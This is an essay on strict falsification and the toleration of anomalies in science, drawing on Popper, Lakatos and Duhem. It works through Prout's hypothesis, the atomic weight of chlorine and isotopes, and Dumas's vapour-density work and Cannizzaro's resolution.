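# Strict falsification and the toleration of anomalies in the history of science

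## What strict falsification demands and why a failed prediction is ambiguous

To falsify a theory is to show by observation or experiment that it is false. Strict falsification is the rule that scientists must reject a theory once an accepted observation contradicts its prediction. The philosopher Karl Popper made the idea famous. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), first published in German in 1934, he held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some conceivable observation would contradict it.

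Scientists have given up some theories after an apparent refutation that later proved right, at least in their central idea. This is called premature abandonment. Scientists have also kept theories despite contrary results, in some cases until the results were overturned and in others long after the theory should have been dropped. Any prediction rests on auxiliary assumptions, which are further premises about instruments, conditions or other objects. An anomaly is an accepted result that conflicts with what a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together predict. In hindsight, one can often tell whether the fault lay in the measurement, the calculation, an unseen cause, a background assumption or the theory itself. As a matter of elementary logic, scientists at the time could not have told this from the failed prediction alone.

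### The logic of refutation

Astronomers who want to know where a planet will stand next month cannot get the answer from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation alone. They also need the planet's earlier position, as Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, points out, along with its mass, the number and masses of the other bodies in the solar system, and an estimate of how far the Earth's atmosphere bends the light on its way to the telescope. Write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The prediction then has the form:

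(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

Suppose that O turns out to be false. By the rule that logicians call *modus tollens* (if p implies q, and q is false, then p is false), it follows that:

not (T and A₁ and … and Aₙ).

A failed prediction shows that at least one of the premises is false, but not which one or how many. This is called Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who explained it in 1906, nearly thirty years before Popper's book.

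Popper used a thread and a weight to illustrate causal explanation, and the Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) later used the same example against simple ideas of refutation in a conference volume, Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. The law under test is that a thread breaks under any load greater than its breaking strength. Someone hangs a two-pound iron weight on a thread with a breaking strength of one pound, and the thread holds. Perhaps the law is false. But perhaps the thread was damp and damp thread is stronger, or the scales were wrong and the weight was only one pound, or a magnet hidden in the ceiling took up part of the load. Each of these explanations would remove the contradiction, but they are not equally good, because the experimenter can dry the thread, check the scales and look above the ceiling. A single failed prediction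 doesn't show which assumption is false, though further work may rule some out.

This last point separates two theses that often share a name. The weak thesis, in Lakatos's terms, is that no experiment can directly refute one chosen premise. The strong thesis adds that no rational rule can select among the possible repairs, and Lakatos thought that the American philosopher W. V. Quine came close to holding it. Only the weak thesis follows from the logic above. If the strong thesis were true, it would make no sense to say that scientists had given up a theory too early or kept it too long, since every repair would be equally reasonable. One ordinary way to choose, according to Worrall, is to consider whether there are independent grounds for thinking the auxiliary assumptions more likely to be true than the theory.

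Popper recognized this problem. He wrote that a failed prediction falsifies the whole system of statements used to derive it, but doesn't show which of those statements are false. He left the choice of which statement to revise largely to the investigator's scientific instinct, guided by further tests. He also warned that the decisive advance often comes from changing a premise everyone had thought harmless, and gave Einstein's revision of the concept of simultaneity as an example.

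### Refutation by facts and refutation by decision

Lakatos distinguished several doctrines called falsificationism. Dogmatic falsificationism is the view that theories are guesses but observations are certain, so an observation that contradicts a theory conclusively disproves it.

Lakatos thought the view untenable for three reasons. First, observation reports depend on theory. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, against the doctrine that heavenly bodies are perfect spheres, his report was only as reliable as his telescope and the optics behind it, and his contemporaries disputed both. Second, a statement can follow only from other statements, not from an experience, so observation reports are fallible. Third, some of the best theories forbid nothing observable unless one adds that no other influence is at work. Lakatos imagined a physicist before Einstein who finds a small planet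 off its computed path. The physicist supposes that an unknown planet is pulling on it. A larger telescope reveals nothing, so he supposes that a cloud of dust hides the unknown planet. A satellite detects no cloud, so he supposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. If any of these guesses had been confirmed, it would have counted as a triumph for Newton's theory. The theory excludes what the astronomers see only if nothing else relevant is happening anywhere, and no one can observe that.

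Naive methodological falsificationism is the defensible form of strict falsification. Its adherents know that observation reports can be wrong, so they use the techniques that specialists currently trust to decide which reports to accept. They also decide which auxiliary assumptions to treat as settled background. If the theory, combined with those assumptions, contradicts the accepted reports, they reject it, even though they could be mistaken. Their riskiest decision is to rule out other influences. The recommended procedure is to name particular disturbing factors, test for each, and treat the assumption that there are none as well supported if the tests keep coming out negative.

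Rejecting a theory on these terms does not disprove it, and Lakatos observed that the method may well lead scientists to eliminate a true theory and accept a false one. Its defenders accept this risk because they see no other way for science to get rid of errors. Since they expect some theories to be abandoned too early, one or two such cases are not evidence against the rule. Judging it requires knowing how often such cases happen, how much harm they do, and whether any other policy does better. In 1935 the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath objected that eliminating a hypothesis might turn out to have hindered progress. Lakatos replied that this objection has no force while the only alternative is chaos. His theory of research programmes was an attempt to provide a better alternative.

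### What Popper held

Popper did not hold the dogmatic view, though it is often attributed to him. He granted that anyone can evade a refutation by inventing an auxiliary hypothesis for the purpose, changing the definitions, doubting the experimenter, or doubting the theoretician's skill. Because logic cannot prevent this, he proposed rules of method that scientists would agree to follow.

Popper's best-known rule forbids ad hoc changes, which scientists make only to remove an anomaly and which have no new testable consequences. He allowed a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the whole system more open to refutation than before. Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, on which no two electrons in an atom can share the same quantum state, easily met this standard. Popper's example of a hypothesis that failed it was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that bodies contract in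 their direction of motion, which explained why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether. He said that the proposal had no falsifiable consequences. In a later footnote he admitted that this was a mistake, which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had pointed out, and that the contraction hypothesis was merely less testable than special relativity. Popper misjudged his own example decades after the event, which suggests that working scientists would find the rule hard to apply when a hypothesis is new.

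Popper also held that a few stray reports do not falsify a theory. The contrary effect must be reproducible, which means that someone has proposed a modest general hypothesis describing it and that this hypothesis has itself survived testing. A report of a family of white ravens in the New York zoo would be enough to falsify "all ravens are black", since anyone can go and look. The requirement protects a theory against one careless measurement, but much less against a mistake that every laboratory repeats because all of them share the same faulty assumption about what they are measuring.

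In other respects Popper was strict. He would not let scientists set aside a contrary result by appealing to derivations that someone might discover in the future, which is a hard rule for a theory that fails only because the mathematics is not yet good enough. He regarded a falsification as generally final if others could test it. Yet in his reply to the American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he said that he had always stressed the need for some dogmatism, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never find out "where the real power of our theories lies". He did not say there how much dogmatism is enough or when it should stop, and much of the later debate is about how much to allow.

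Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, complained that critics had confused two senses of "falsifiable". In the logical sense, a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation statement contradicts it. In the practical sense, it is falsifiable if it can be conclusively proved false, and no empirical theory can be. He added that this uncertainty should not worry anyone too much. Ernest Rutherford had accepted J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which positive charge fills the whole atomic volume. His students Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden then found that about one alpha particle in twenty thousand bounced back from a thin gold leaf. This did not strictly disprove Thomson's model, but Rutherford and Niels Bohr were satisfied that physics needed a new one.

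### Kuhn's objection

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued from history that no theory ever fits all the facts in its domain, so if every misfit justified rejecting a theory, scientists would have to reject all theories at all times. Lakatos said more bluntly that all theories "are born refuted and die refuted", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016).

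In his paper for the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, Kuhn described most research as "normal science", in which the researcher takes current theory for granted and uses it to solve puzzles. In his account, when an attempted solution fails, colleagues blame the researcher rather than the theory. Tests of the theory itself, such as the 1919 eclipse expedition's test of general relativity, are rare and usually happen because the field is already in crisis or a rival theory exists.

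As an objection to the literal rule this seems to me decisive only in part, and the rule's defenders have an obvious reply.

Strict falsificationists can count only reproducible and well-tested anomalies, but mature theories have those too. Someone must still judge which anomalies are serious, and that judgement, rather than the rule, then determines whether a theory is rejected.

Popper disputed Kuhn's history, replying that rival theories of matter had competed in fruitful discussion since antiquity without any one of them dominating. He also listed some twenty refutations that had led to new theories, from ancient atomism to the discovery of the positron. But in the same pages he conceded that scientists often take a long time to accept a falsification, and usually don't until someone proposes a better theory. This is much of what Kuhn claimed. Even by Popper's account, then, strict falsification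 is a poor description of how scientists behave, and the open question is whether it is good advice.

### Pursuit, acceptance and the charge of delay

The advice might concern whether to accept a theory, which means believing it, or whether to pursue it, which means working on it by deriving more consequences, improving the apparatus or searching for the missing planet. Pursuit can be reasonable without acceptance. Ball (2015) recalls in *Throwing the book at bad ideas* that Max Planck introduced the quantum while regarding it as a mathematical convenience, not a real physical entity. Bohr went on developing a model of the atom whose basic assumptions were inconsistent with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos defended him on the ground that it may be rational to put an inconsistency into temporary quarantine and carry on.

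Strict falsification, as Lakatos read it, forbids scientists to keep working on an eliminated theory as well as to accept it, since it counts further work as irrational. The ban on further work causes most of the harm that a mistaken rejection can do. Chemists who stop believing a true theory may well find their mistake if a few of them keep testing it, but they will find it only by accident if they all stop. However, pursuing a theory takes up money and careers, and no science has enough of either to pursue every theory that has ever failed a test.

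Popular histories often claim that some error set science back by decades. The science writer Ball distrusts such claims. He criticizes the cosmologist Joe Silk for saying that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy held back the Sun-centred system of Copernicus, and the physicist Steven Weinberg for saying that Descartes delayed the reception of Newton's physics in France. In both cases, the claim is that a bad theory delayed a good one. The claim that a false refutation delayed a good theory has the same structure and needs evidence on three points.

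1. Scientists dropped the theory. It is not enough that many of them doubted it, if others went on working on it.
2. The contrary result was the reason. Theories also lose support because a rival explains more, because no one can think of a mechanism, or because their advocates die or move on.
3. Keeping the theory would have brought the later success sooner, with the instruments, mathematics and neighbouring knowledge of the time.

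The last of these is the hardest to establish, because it concerns something that did not happen. Ball points out that physicists had no widely accepted evidence that quantization was a fundamental property of nature until Einstein's work on the specific heat of solids in 1907, and that quanta would not have been a good theory if Newton had proposed them without any basis. One source of evidence is whatever eventually settled the matter. If it was an instrument that no one could have built earlier, rejecting the theory did little harm. Another is the record of anyone who refused to give up, which shows how far persistence could get. Ball also makes the stronger claim that progress would be impossible if scientists dropped a theory the moment an experiment seemed to contradict it. A handful of delays would not establish that, particularly as writers remember the rejected theories that came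 back and forget the rest.

Most of the famous cases are older than Popper's book of 1934, so the scientists in them cannot have been following its rules. Applied to these cases, "strict falsification" means treating a contrary result as sufficient reason to give up a theory. Popper denied that history could test his methodology, which he regarded as a philosophical discipline and perhaps in part a proposal about how scientists should proceed. Lakatos disagreed, and counted it against a theory of rationality if it made too much good science look irrational. Even if the methodology is a proposal, history offers some evidence of what scientists lose by following or ignoring it. Chemists had been arguing over one such case, William Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights, for more than a century before Popper wrote.

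## Prout's hypothesis and the atomic weight of chlorine

An element's atomic weight is the weight of its atoms relative to those of a standard element. Nineteenth-century chemists could not weigh single atoms, so they calculated atomic weights from the proportions in which elements combine and from gas densities. William Prout (1785–1850), an English physician and chemist, noticed that many of these weights were close to whole multiples of hydrogen's. In two anonymous papers of 1815 and 1816, he proposed that this held for the elements generally, and that hydrogen might be the primary matter from which the others are made.

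Giunta, in *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of classic papers, distinguishes the multiples hypothesis, that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, from the protyle hypothesis, that the atoms of other elements consist of hydrogen. "Protyle" comes from the Greek for "first matter". Deriving the multiples hypothesis from the protyle hypothesis requires several auxiliary assumptions: that all atoms of an element weigh the same, that hydrogen atoms weigh as much bound together as they do apart, that the chemist's samples are pure, and that the analysis is accurate. John Dalton had made the equal weight of an element's atoms a postulate of his atomic theory a decade or so earlier. When chlorine's atomic weight turned out not to be a whole number, any of these assumptions could have been wrong.

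### How Prout arrived at whole numbers

Prout took most of his figures from other chemists and then corrected them. *Prout's hypothesis* (Giunta, 2003) lists the measured gas densities that Prout quoted and the ones he adopted. Dividing each by the density of hydrogen shows how much the corrections mattered.

| Gas | Measured density (air = 1) | Multiple of hydrogen | Prout's density | Multiple of hydrogen |
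|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 0.073 | 1 | 0.06944 | 1 |
| Nitrogen | 0.969 | 13.3 | 0.9722 | 14.0 |
| Oxygen | 1.104 | 15.1 | 1.1111 | 16.0 |
| Chlorine | 2.483 | 34.0 | 2.5 | 36.0 |

Prout calculated the densities of oxygen and nitrogen on the mistaken view that air is a chemical compound with fixed proportions. Hydrogen was too light for anyone to weigh accurately, so he calculated its density from that of ammonia, in which three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen condense into two. If h is the density of hydrogen, and the densities of nitrogen and ammonia are 0.9722 and 0.5902, then (3h + 0.9722)/2 = 0.5902, which gives h = 0.0694. This was an excellent value, obtained decades before hydrogen's density was measured accurately by direct means.

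Prout's treatment of chlorine is harder to defend. Humphry Davy had measured the density of hydrogen chloride gas as 1.278. Prout raised this to 1.2845 because his calculated densities for oxygen and nitrogen were slightly above the measured ones, and he thought Davy's figure was probably low in the same proportion. Hydrogen chloride contains equal volumes of its two elements, so he calculated the density of chlorine as 2 × 1.2845 − 0.0694, or very nearly 2.5, which is 36 times that of hydrogen. The modern ratio is about 35.2, so Prout had the wrong whole number for the element that later did most to discredit his hypothesis.

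Other figures were looser still. Prout gave phosphorus a weight equal to 14 hydrogens, although some of his own experiments pointed to about 16. *Elements and Atoms* notes more generally that analyses accurate to one per cent would put potassium anywhere between 39 and 41. The multiples hypothesis was a guess that such imprecise data could neither support nor refute. According to Brock, in *The Life and Work of William Prout*, the papers were so confused that readers took away the idea about hydrogen and missed the more important theme, Avogadro's hypothesis about the number of molecules in a gas.

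### Forty years of tests

Prout left it to Thomas Thomson, a Glasgow chemist, to promote his idea, and Thomson published a large set of supporting analyses in a book in 1825. Jöns Jacob Berzelius of Sweden, the leading analyst of the time, wrote that the kindest thing Thomson's contemporaries could do was "to forget that it was ever published". Thomson did not help his case when he said in his defence that he had assumed chemists would credit him with doing the analysis properly, and not in the way his book described (Farrar, 1965, *Nineteenth-Century Speculations on the Complexity of the Chemical Elements*).

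Berzelius found no simple relation between atomic weights, and chemists in Germany and France accepted this on his authority. English chemists mostly sided with Prout until Edward Turner, working at the invitation of the British Association, concluded in 1833 that the hypothesis was not exact. Frederick Penny agreed in 1839. But in 1839–40 Jean-Baptiste Dumas and his Belgian pupil Jean Stas redetermined the atomic weight of carbon and found that it fitted Prout's hypothesis exactly. Dumas's results on the composition of water, published in 1843, also fitted.

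In 1842 and 1843 the Genevan chemist Charles Marignac showed that chlorine's atomic weight was close to 35.5, which did not fit Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Marignac thought the hypothesis might still be sound if the unit were half a hydrogen atom, and he attributed the small discrepancies in silver, potassium, bromine, iodine and nitrogen to the difficulty of the experiments. At the end of 1857 Dumas went further and allowed multiples of 1, 0.5 or 0.25 times the weight of hydrogen.

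Each reduction of the unit made agreement easier to get and less informative, which is the kind of change that Popper's rule forbids. Atomic weights scattered at random would lie on average 0.25 from the nearest whole number, but only about 0.06 from the nearest quarter. Marignac later observed, correctly, that the unity of matter would be just as probable if the unit were a hundredth or a thousandth of a hydrogen atom. But with a unit of a thousandth, no balance of the period could have contradicted the multiples hypothesis.

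### Stas's analyses

Stas set out to settle the question. In *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860) he recalled starting with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle, so bias against it does not explain his result. He chose elements that form stable compounds and that chemists generally thought followed the principle, and he determined the ratios between them by several methods. The weights below use the usual scale of the time, with oxygen as 8.

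| Element | Stas | Prout's followers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 107.943 | 108 | −0.057 |
| Chlorine | 35.46 | 35.5 | −0.04 |
| Potassium | 39.13 | 39 | +0.13 |
| Sodium | 23.05 | 23 | +0.05 |
| Nitrogen | 14.04 | 14 | +0.04 |
| Sulphur | 16.037 | 16 | +0.037 |
| Lead (from sulphate) | 103.453 | 103.5 | −0.047 |

The differences were small, but the measurements were very consistent. In one series, Stas found that 100 parts of silver combined with between 32.841 and 32.850 parts of chlorine. Prout's law, with silver at 108 and chlorine at 35.5, required 32.870. Marignac, reviewing the work the same year, reckoned that the gaps were six to eight times the greatest difference between results within a series, and thirteen or fourteen times in two cases. Comparing each gap with the full range of results in its series gives smaller multiples for most of the series, most commonly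 between two and six. In all twelve series, though, the value Prout's law required fell outside the range of the results. Random error could not have produced this, because it scatters results in both directions.

A constant error could have produced such a gap between Stas's results and Prout's whole numbers. If a method shifts every result the same way, repeated measurements will agree closely on a wrong number. This seems to have happened with sodium. Its gap was one of the two largest, at about fourteen times the range of the results, yet the modern value is 22.99, nearer to Prout's 23 than to Stas's 23.05. Scientific American's *Atomic Weights*, a historical sketch, points to a likely reason. Stas dropped dry sodium chloride into silver nitrate solution, and the silver chloride that formed could trap some of the salt before it reacted. He would then have needed too much salt for a given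 amount of silver, making sodium come out too heavy. The measurement was at fault for sodium, but this error did not account for chlorine, whose accepted weight was still 35.46 sixty years later.

Stas concluded that Prout's law was "a pure illusion", even with Dumas's smaller units, and that the elements were distinct entities with no simple relation between their weights. His weights for ammonium and nitrogen differed by 4.02, rather than the 4 expected from four hydrogen atoms. He suspected that hydrogen weighed about half a per cent more than chemists assumed, which would mean that the standard Prout had used was wrong.

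### Marignac's reply

Marignac accepted that Stas had worked far more carefully than he had, and he did not expect further refinements to bring the atomic weights closer to the values Prout's hypothesis predicted. But he thought Stas's verdict against the hypothesis was too absolute, and gave quite different kinds of reasons.

Marignac doubted that chemical compounds always contain their elements in exact atomic proportions. When heated, pure sulphuric acid gives off vapour until it holds about one per cent too much water, and then it distils unchanged. Silver nitrate might likewise hold a tiny, constant excess of one component, in which case every analysis of it, however careful, would repeat the same error. He therefore wanted each atomic weight checked through entirely unrelated compounds. This was a specific, testable auxiliary assumption, and Stas tested it. By 1865, as Farrar records,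 Marignac had to admit that variable composition was not significant in the compounds Stas had used.

He also argued that the weights were too close to Prout's numbers for the agreement to be accidental. The average difference was 0.056, about a ninth of the half-unit. He compared Prout's law to the gas laws of Boyle and Gay-Lussac. Precise measurement had shown those laws to be inexact, but physicists kept them because they probably expressed the normal behaviour of gases apart from some disturbing influence. For atomic weights, he suggested that whatever had bound the primordial atoms into groups might also have altered how gravity acted on them, so that a group did not weigh exactly the sum of its parts. He said that he attached no importance to this suggestion.

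If the true weights of the seven elements in the table could fall anywhere, the chance of their lying on average this close to a whole or half number would be roughly one in two hundred. That figure overstates the case against coincidence, because Stas had picked elements with a reputation for obeying Prout's law. The American chemist F. W. Clarke, who recalculated the atomic weights in 1882, began with a strong prejudice against Prout's hypothesis and ended by giving it "a very respectful consideration". In 1901 the English physicist Robert Strutt made a proper calculation in *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers* and put the probability of a coincidence at no more than one in a thousand.

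By 1901 chemists had good evidence that atomic weights were not whole numbers, and also that they were closer to whole numbers than chance would explain. Neither Stas's conclusion nor Prout's law in its original form accounted for both results.

### Mixed elements

Chemists could accept both Prout's hypothesis and the measured atomic weight of chlorine if they gave up Dalton's postulate that all atoms of an element weigh the same. If an element were a mixture of atoms with different whole-number weights, its average weight could be a fraction. The French chemist Paul Schützenberger raised this possibility, and the English chemist William Crookes developed it in an 1886 address. Crookes supposed that most calcium atoms weigh 40, some weigh 39 or 41, and fewer weigh 38 or 42.

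Crookes believed that chemistry could test this. By repeated precipitation he split yttria, the oxide of what chemists took to be one element, into fractions that glowed with different spectra, and he called the components "meta-elements". Aston (1922) reports in *Isotopes* that better analysis showed Crookes had been separating a mixture of ordinary elements, each with its own spectrum and atomic weight. Chemists then dropped the theory, although the idea was close to the truth.

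Francis Aston, a Cambridge physicist, also explained why Crookes's kind of test could hardly have succeeded. Atoms of the same element behave alike in chemical reactions, and any sample large enough to weigh contains an immense number of them, so chemical analysis gives only their average weight. Nobody had positive evidence that an element's atoms were equal in weight until physicists began deflecting beams of charged atoms in the early twentieth century. Aston called chemists' choice of Dalton over Prout "as wise in principle as it was wrong in fact". They had accepted Dalton's postulate of equal weights for a hundred years because it was simple and the alternative was of no use in their work.

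The evidence came from radioactivity. In 1906 Bertram Boltwood at Yale discovered a radioactive substance, ionium, that he could not separate from thorium once their salts had been mixed. Chemists in Berlin tried for years to separate the two and failed, although their methods could detect very slight changes in concentration. Chemists found other inseparable pairs, and by 1910 the English chemist Frederick Soddy was arguing that elements could be chemically identical but differ in atomic weight. He later named such elements isotopes, from the Greek for "same place", because they share a place in the periodic table.

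Aston extended this to ordinary elements with an instrument called the mass spectrograph. An electric discharge strips electrons from a gas, leaving positively charged atoms and molecules. Slits narrow these into a thin beam, which an electric field bends one way and a magnetic field bends back, so that particles with the same ratio of mass to charge meet at one point on a photographic plate. In *The Constitution of the Elements* (1919), he reported that chlorine gave lines at 35 and 37. In *Isotopes and Atomic Weights*, he added that there was no trace of a line at 35.46, so no chlorine atom has the atomic weight that Stas had carefully measured.

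The lighter line was three or four times as strong as the heavier, which is consistent with the chemists' figure of 35.46. If f is the fraction of atoms with mass 37, the average is 35 + 2f, which equals 35.46 when f = 0.23, or about 3.3 light atoms for each heavy one. Marignac had chosen his half unit to fit a coincidence, since a mixture of roughly three to one happens to average close to 35.5. Bromine's atomic weight agreed with Prout's hypothesis, also by coincidence. It is very near 80, but Aston found that bromine consists of almost equal numbers of atoms with masses 79 and 81, and none with 80.

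With oxygen set at 16, every atomic mass Aston had measured by 1920, except hydrogen's, was a whole number to within one part in a thousand, a result known as the whole-number rule. Hydrogen's mass was 1.008. Stas had glimpsed this anomaly, which arose because the other assumption, that units weigh the same together as apart, was also false. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4 × 1.0077 = 4.031 units and a helium atom weighs 4.00, a loss of a little under 0.8 per cent. Physicists call the missing mass the mass defect. By Einstein's equivalence of mass and energy, it corresponds to the energy released when the particles bind. Marignac's unexplained influence on the weight of a group was real, but it did not involve a change in the law of gravity.

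How much of Prout's hypothesis survives depends partly on how it is defined. Hydrogen is not the common measure of atomic weights, and Aston wrote that the simple additive version of the theory was known to be false. But the central idea was right, in that atoms of all elements are built from a few kinds of unit of nearly equal mass. These units are the proton, which is the hydrogen nucleus, and the neutron, which was unknown until 1932.

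### What the rejection cost

Many chemists stopped believing in Prout's law after 1860 because of Stas's contrary weights, but it is much less clear that they stopped working on the idea. Farrar argues against the common opinion that speculation about compound elements was an eccentric fringe activity, and lists many of the century's leading chemists among those who took part. Lord Rayleigh, Strutt's father, began measuring gas densities as another test of Prout's hypothesis, and the work led to the discovery of argon and the other inert gases. Lakatos later made Prout a leading example of a research programme, which also requires that people had continued the work.

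More persistence probably would not have led to the discovery of isotopes much sooner. Crookes persisted for years with the best chemical methods available, and they misled him. Isotopes were very hard to separate even for people who knew what they were looking for. When Aston tried to separate the isotopes of neon by diffusion, many thousands of operations produced a difference in density of 0.7 per cent. The decisive evidence required radioactivity, which nobody knew of before 1896, and controlled beams of charged atoms. Theory would not have supplied the idea either. Kragh (2011), in *The isotope effect*, finds that none of the early twentieth-century models of the atom predicted atoms of one element with different weights.

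Lead is the one exception I can find to this verdict, and it deserves some weight.

Lead from uranium and thorium ores is the end product of radioactive decay, and its atomic weight can differ from that of ordinary lead by about half a per cent. Stas's two values for lead, one from the sulphate and one from the nitrate, differed by less than a hundredth of a per cent. A chemist of his skill could therefore have discovered in the 1860s that lead's atomic weight depended on where it was mined, if he had chosen the right ores. Someone who took the idea of mixed elements seriously had a reason to compare samples from different places. But before the discovery of radioactivity he had no reason to favour uranium ores, and most elements would have had the same atomic weight wherever the samples came from.

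## Two theories that their own advocates gave up

Chemists who argued over Prout's hypothesis in the 1860s could not separate the isotopes of chlorine. Dumas was much closer to an answer when he lost faith in a different hypothesis in the 1830s. His measurements were sound, and a little-known contemporary interpreted them correctly within about a year. In the winter of 1925–26 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger put aside an equation for the electron because it gave slightly wrong values for the hydrogen spectrum. Both men wanted their theories to succeed, so hostility does not explain either decision.

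### Equal volumes, equal numbers

One gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. If water is HO, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it is H₂O, the ratio is 16, and if it is HO₂, 4. Norton (2020) explains in *The Determination of Atomic Weights* that chemists had to know either the formula or the atomic weight to find the other.

In 1811 the Italian physicist Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of all gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. He noted that this made the relative weights of gas molecules easy to find, because they are in the same ratio as the gases' densities. The hypothesis also implied, surprisingly, that oxygen molecules split when they react with hydrogen. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen give two volumes of steam, so the steam contains twice as many molecules as the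 oxygen did. Avogadro concluded that molecules of the common elementary gases consist of at least two atoms, and chemists now write the reaction as 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O.

### Dumas's vapour densities

Few elements are gases at room temperature. In 1826 Dumas published a simple way to measure the vapour densities of the others. He put a sample in a glass bulb and heated the bulb until the sample had all turned to vapour and driven out the air. Then he sealed the neck, let the bulb cool, and weighed it. He had already weighed the bulb full of air, and he found its volume by filling it with liquid.

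Let r be the density of an element's vapour divided by that of hydrogen, and n the number of atoms in its molecule. A hydrogen molecule has two atoms of weight 1, so the element's atomic weight is A = 2r/n. If n is 2, the atomic weight is r. The table uses the densities that Salvi (2026) collected in *On the Birth of Modern Chemistry*. The accepted weights came from chemical analysis, analogies between compounds, and specific heats.

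| Element | Density (air = 1) | Atomic weight if n = 2 | Accepted weight at the time | n that fits | Atomic weight with that n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine | 8.716 | 125.5 | 126.5 | 2 | 125.5 |
| Mercury | 6.976 | 100.5 | 202.5 | 1 | 201 |
| Phosphorus | 4.42 | 63.6 | 31.4 | 4 | 31.8 |
| Sulphur | 6.551 | 94.3 | 32.2 | 6 | 31.4 |

Dumas made the false auxiliary assumption that the vapours of all elements have two atoms to the molecule. This gave the expected atomic weight for iodine, but half the accepted weight for mercury, twice the accepted weight for phosphorus and three times that for sulphur. He expected phosphorus molecules to match those of nitrogen because, as Gérard (2002) points out in *Jean-Baptiste Dumas dans les débats théoriques des années 1830-1860*, the two elements are chemically similar and form similar compounds with hydrogen. Sulphur similarly resembles oxygen.

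Historians disagree about how aware Dumas was of this assumption. The encyclopedia entry *Dumas, Jean-Baptiste-André* faults him for failing to distinguish clearly between atoms and molecules. Hronszky, in *Über die Rolle der Dampfdichtemessungen in der Entwicklung der Atomtheorie*, disputes this by quoting Dumas's 1826 paper, where he wrote that the particles of a gas might be groups of atoms and that no one could yet tell how many atoms each group contained. On this evidence, he knew the assumption was uncertain but had no way to test it.

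Marc-Antoine Gaudin, a mathematician at the Bureau des Longitudes in Paris, published the solution in 1833. He kept Avogadro's hypothesis and let n differ between elements. Mercury vapour is 6.321 times as dense as oxygen, whose molecule has two atoms of weight 16. A mercury molecule therefore weighs 6.321 × 32 = 202.3, which is the accepted weight of one atom. For sulphur, Gaudin dismissed the tripled weight as absurd because it would turn the oxide SO₃ into SO₉. His atom counts matched those in the table, but Parisian chemists took little notice of his work.

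They had some excuse, because agreement with the accepted weight is easier to get if n can be any whole number. For mercury, agreement was still evidence, since the density allowed only 201, 100.5, 67 and so on, and 201 is within one per cent of the accepted figure. For sulphur, the neighbouring candidates were 37.7 and 26.9, so a match between 31.4 and 32.2 was weaker evidence. Gaudin also needed an atomic weight from elsewhere to choose n, whereas Dumas had taken up vapour densities to find atomic weights. According to Hronszky, Dumas refused to rescue one hypothesis with another because he feared the result would be wholly arbitrary.

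### The lecture of 1836

Specific heats offered an independent check. In 1819 Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit had found that an element's atomic weight multiplied by its specific heat, the heat needed to warm a unit weight by one degree, is nearly the same for many solid elements. By this rule the atomic weight of sulphur was 32, which favoured the chemists' figure over the one from its vapour. But Dumas told his Paris audience on 28 May 1836 that the rule also failed for some elements, giving cobalt two-thirds of the weight that its compounds required, and tellurium and silver half.

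These conflicts had different causes. Dulong and Petit's specific heats for cobalt and tellurium were wrong, and Dumas suspected that the cobalt was impure. For silver, the specific heat was right but the accepted atomic weight was wrong, because chemists had written silver oxide as AgO instead of Ag₂O. Together with the mistaken assumption about vapours, these made at least three errors, and correcting only one would have left the methods in disagreement. Duhem's problem is usually stated for a single failed prediction, but Dumas faced several at once, with errors in theory, formula and measurement.

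He ended by saying that nothing necessary remained of chemistry's work on atoms. "If I were master, I would erase the word atom from science," he said, because it went beyond experiment. Yet earlier in the lecture he had called the existence of atoms the most probable conclusion and recommended crystal forms as the best guide to their relative weights. He no longer claimed that gas densities could reveal those weights. Gérard recounts that by 1840 most chemists had turned to equivalents, the proportions in which substances combine, and wrote water as HO, with oxygen's weight set at 8.

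### How Cannizzaro avoided the missing number

Avogadro's hypothesis returned through organic chemistry, which had supplied many new compounds that vaporize without decomposing. In 1843 Charles Gerhardt noticed that organic reactions, as chemists then wrote them, always released water and carbon dioxide in twice the amount of a single molecule. He proposed halving the organic formulas so that they referred to the same volume of vapour as the formulas of mineral chemistry. His colleague Auguste Laurent later argued that free chlorine consists of two-atom molecules that divide when they react.

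In 1858 Stanislao Cannizzaro, a professor at Genoa, published an outline of his course. In it he set the density of hydrogen at 2, so that the density of any gas equals its molecular weight, and used chemical analysis to divide that weight among the elements. He then compared the amounts of one element in different molecules. Carbon contributes 12 units to carbon monoxide, 12 to carbon dioxide, 24 to ethylene and 48 to ether. Every amount is a multiple of 12, so 12 is the atomic weight. Cannizzaro did not need to know how many atoms an element's own molecule contains, or the density of carbon vapour, which no one could measure.

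Dumas had been unable to account for mercury, but it was now fairly easy to explain. Molecules of its two chlorides each appeared to contain 200 units of mercury, with 35.5 units of chlorine in one and 71 in the other. An atom of mercury therefore weighs 200. Since mercury vapour also has a density of 200 on this scale, its molecule is a single atom. Mercury's specific heat, 0.0324, supported this atomic weight, because multiplying the two gives about 6.5, close to the 6.9 for iodine.

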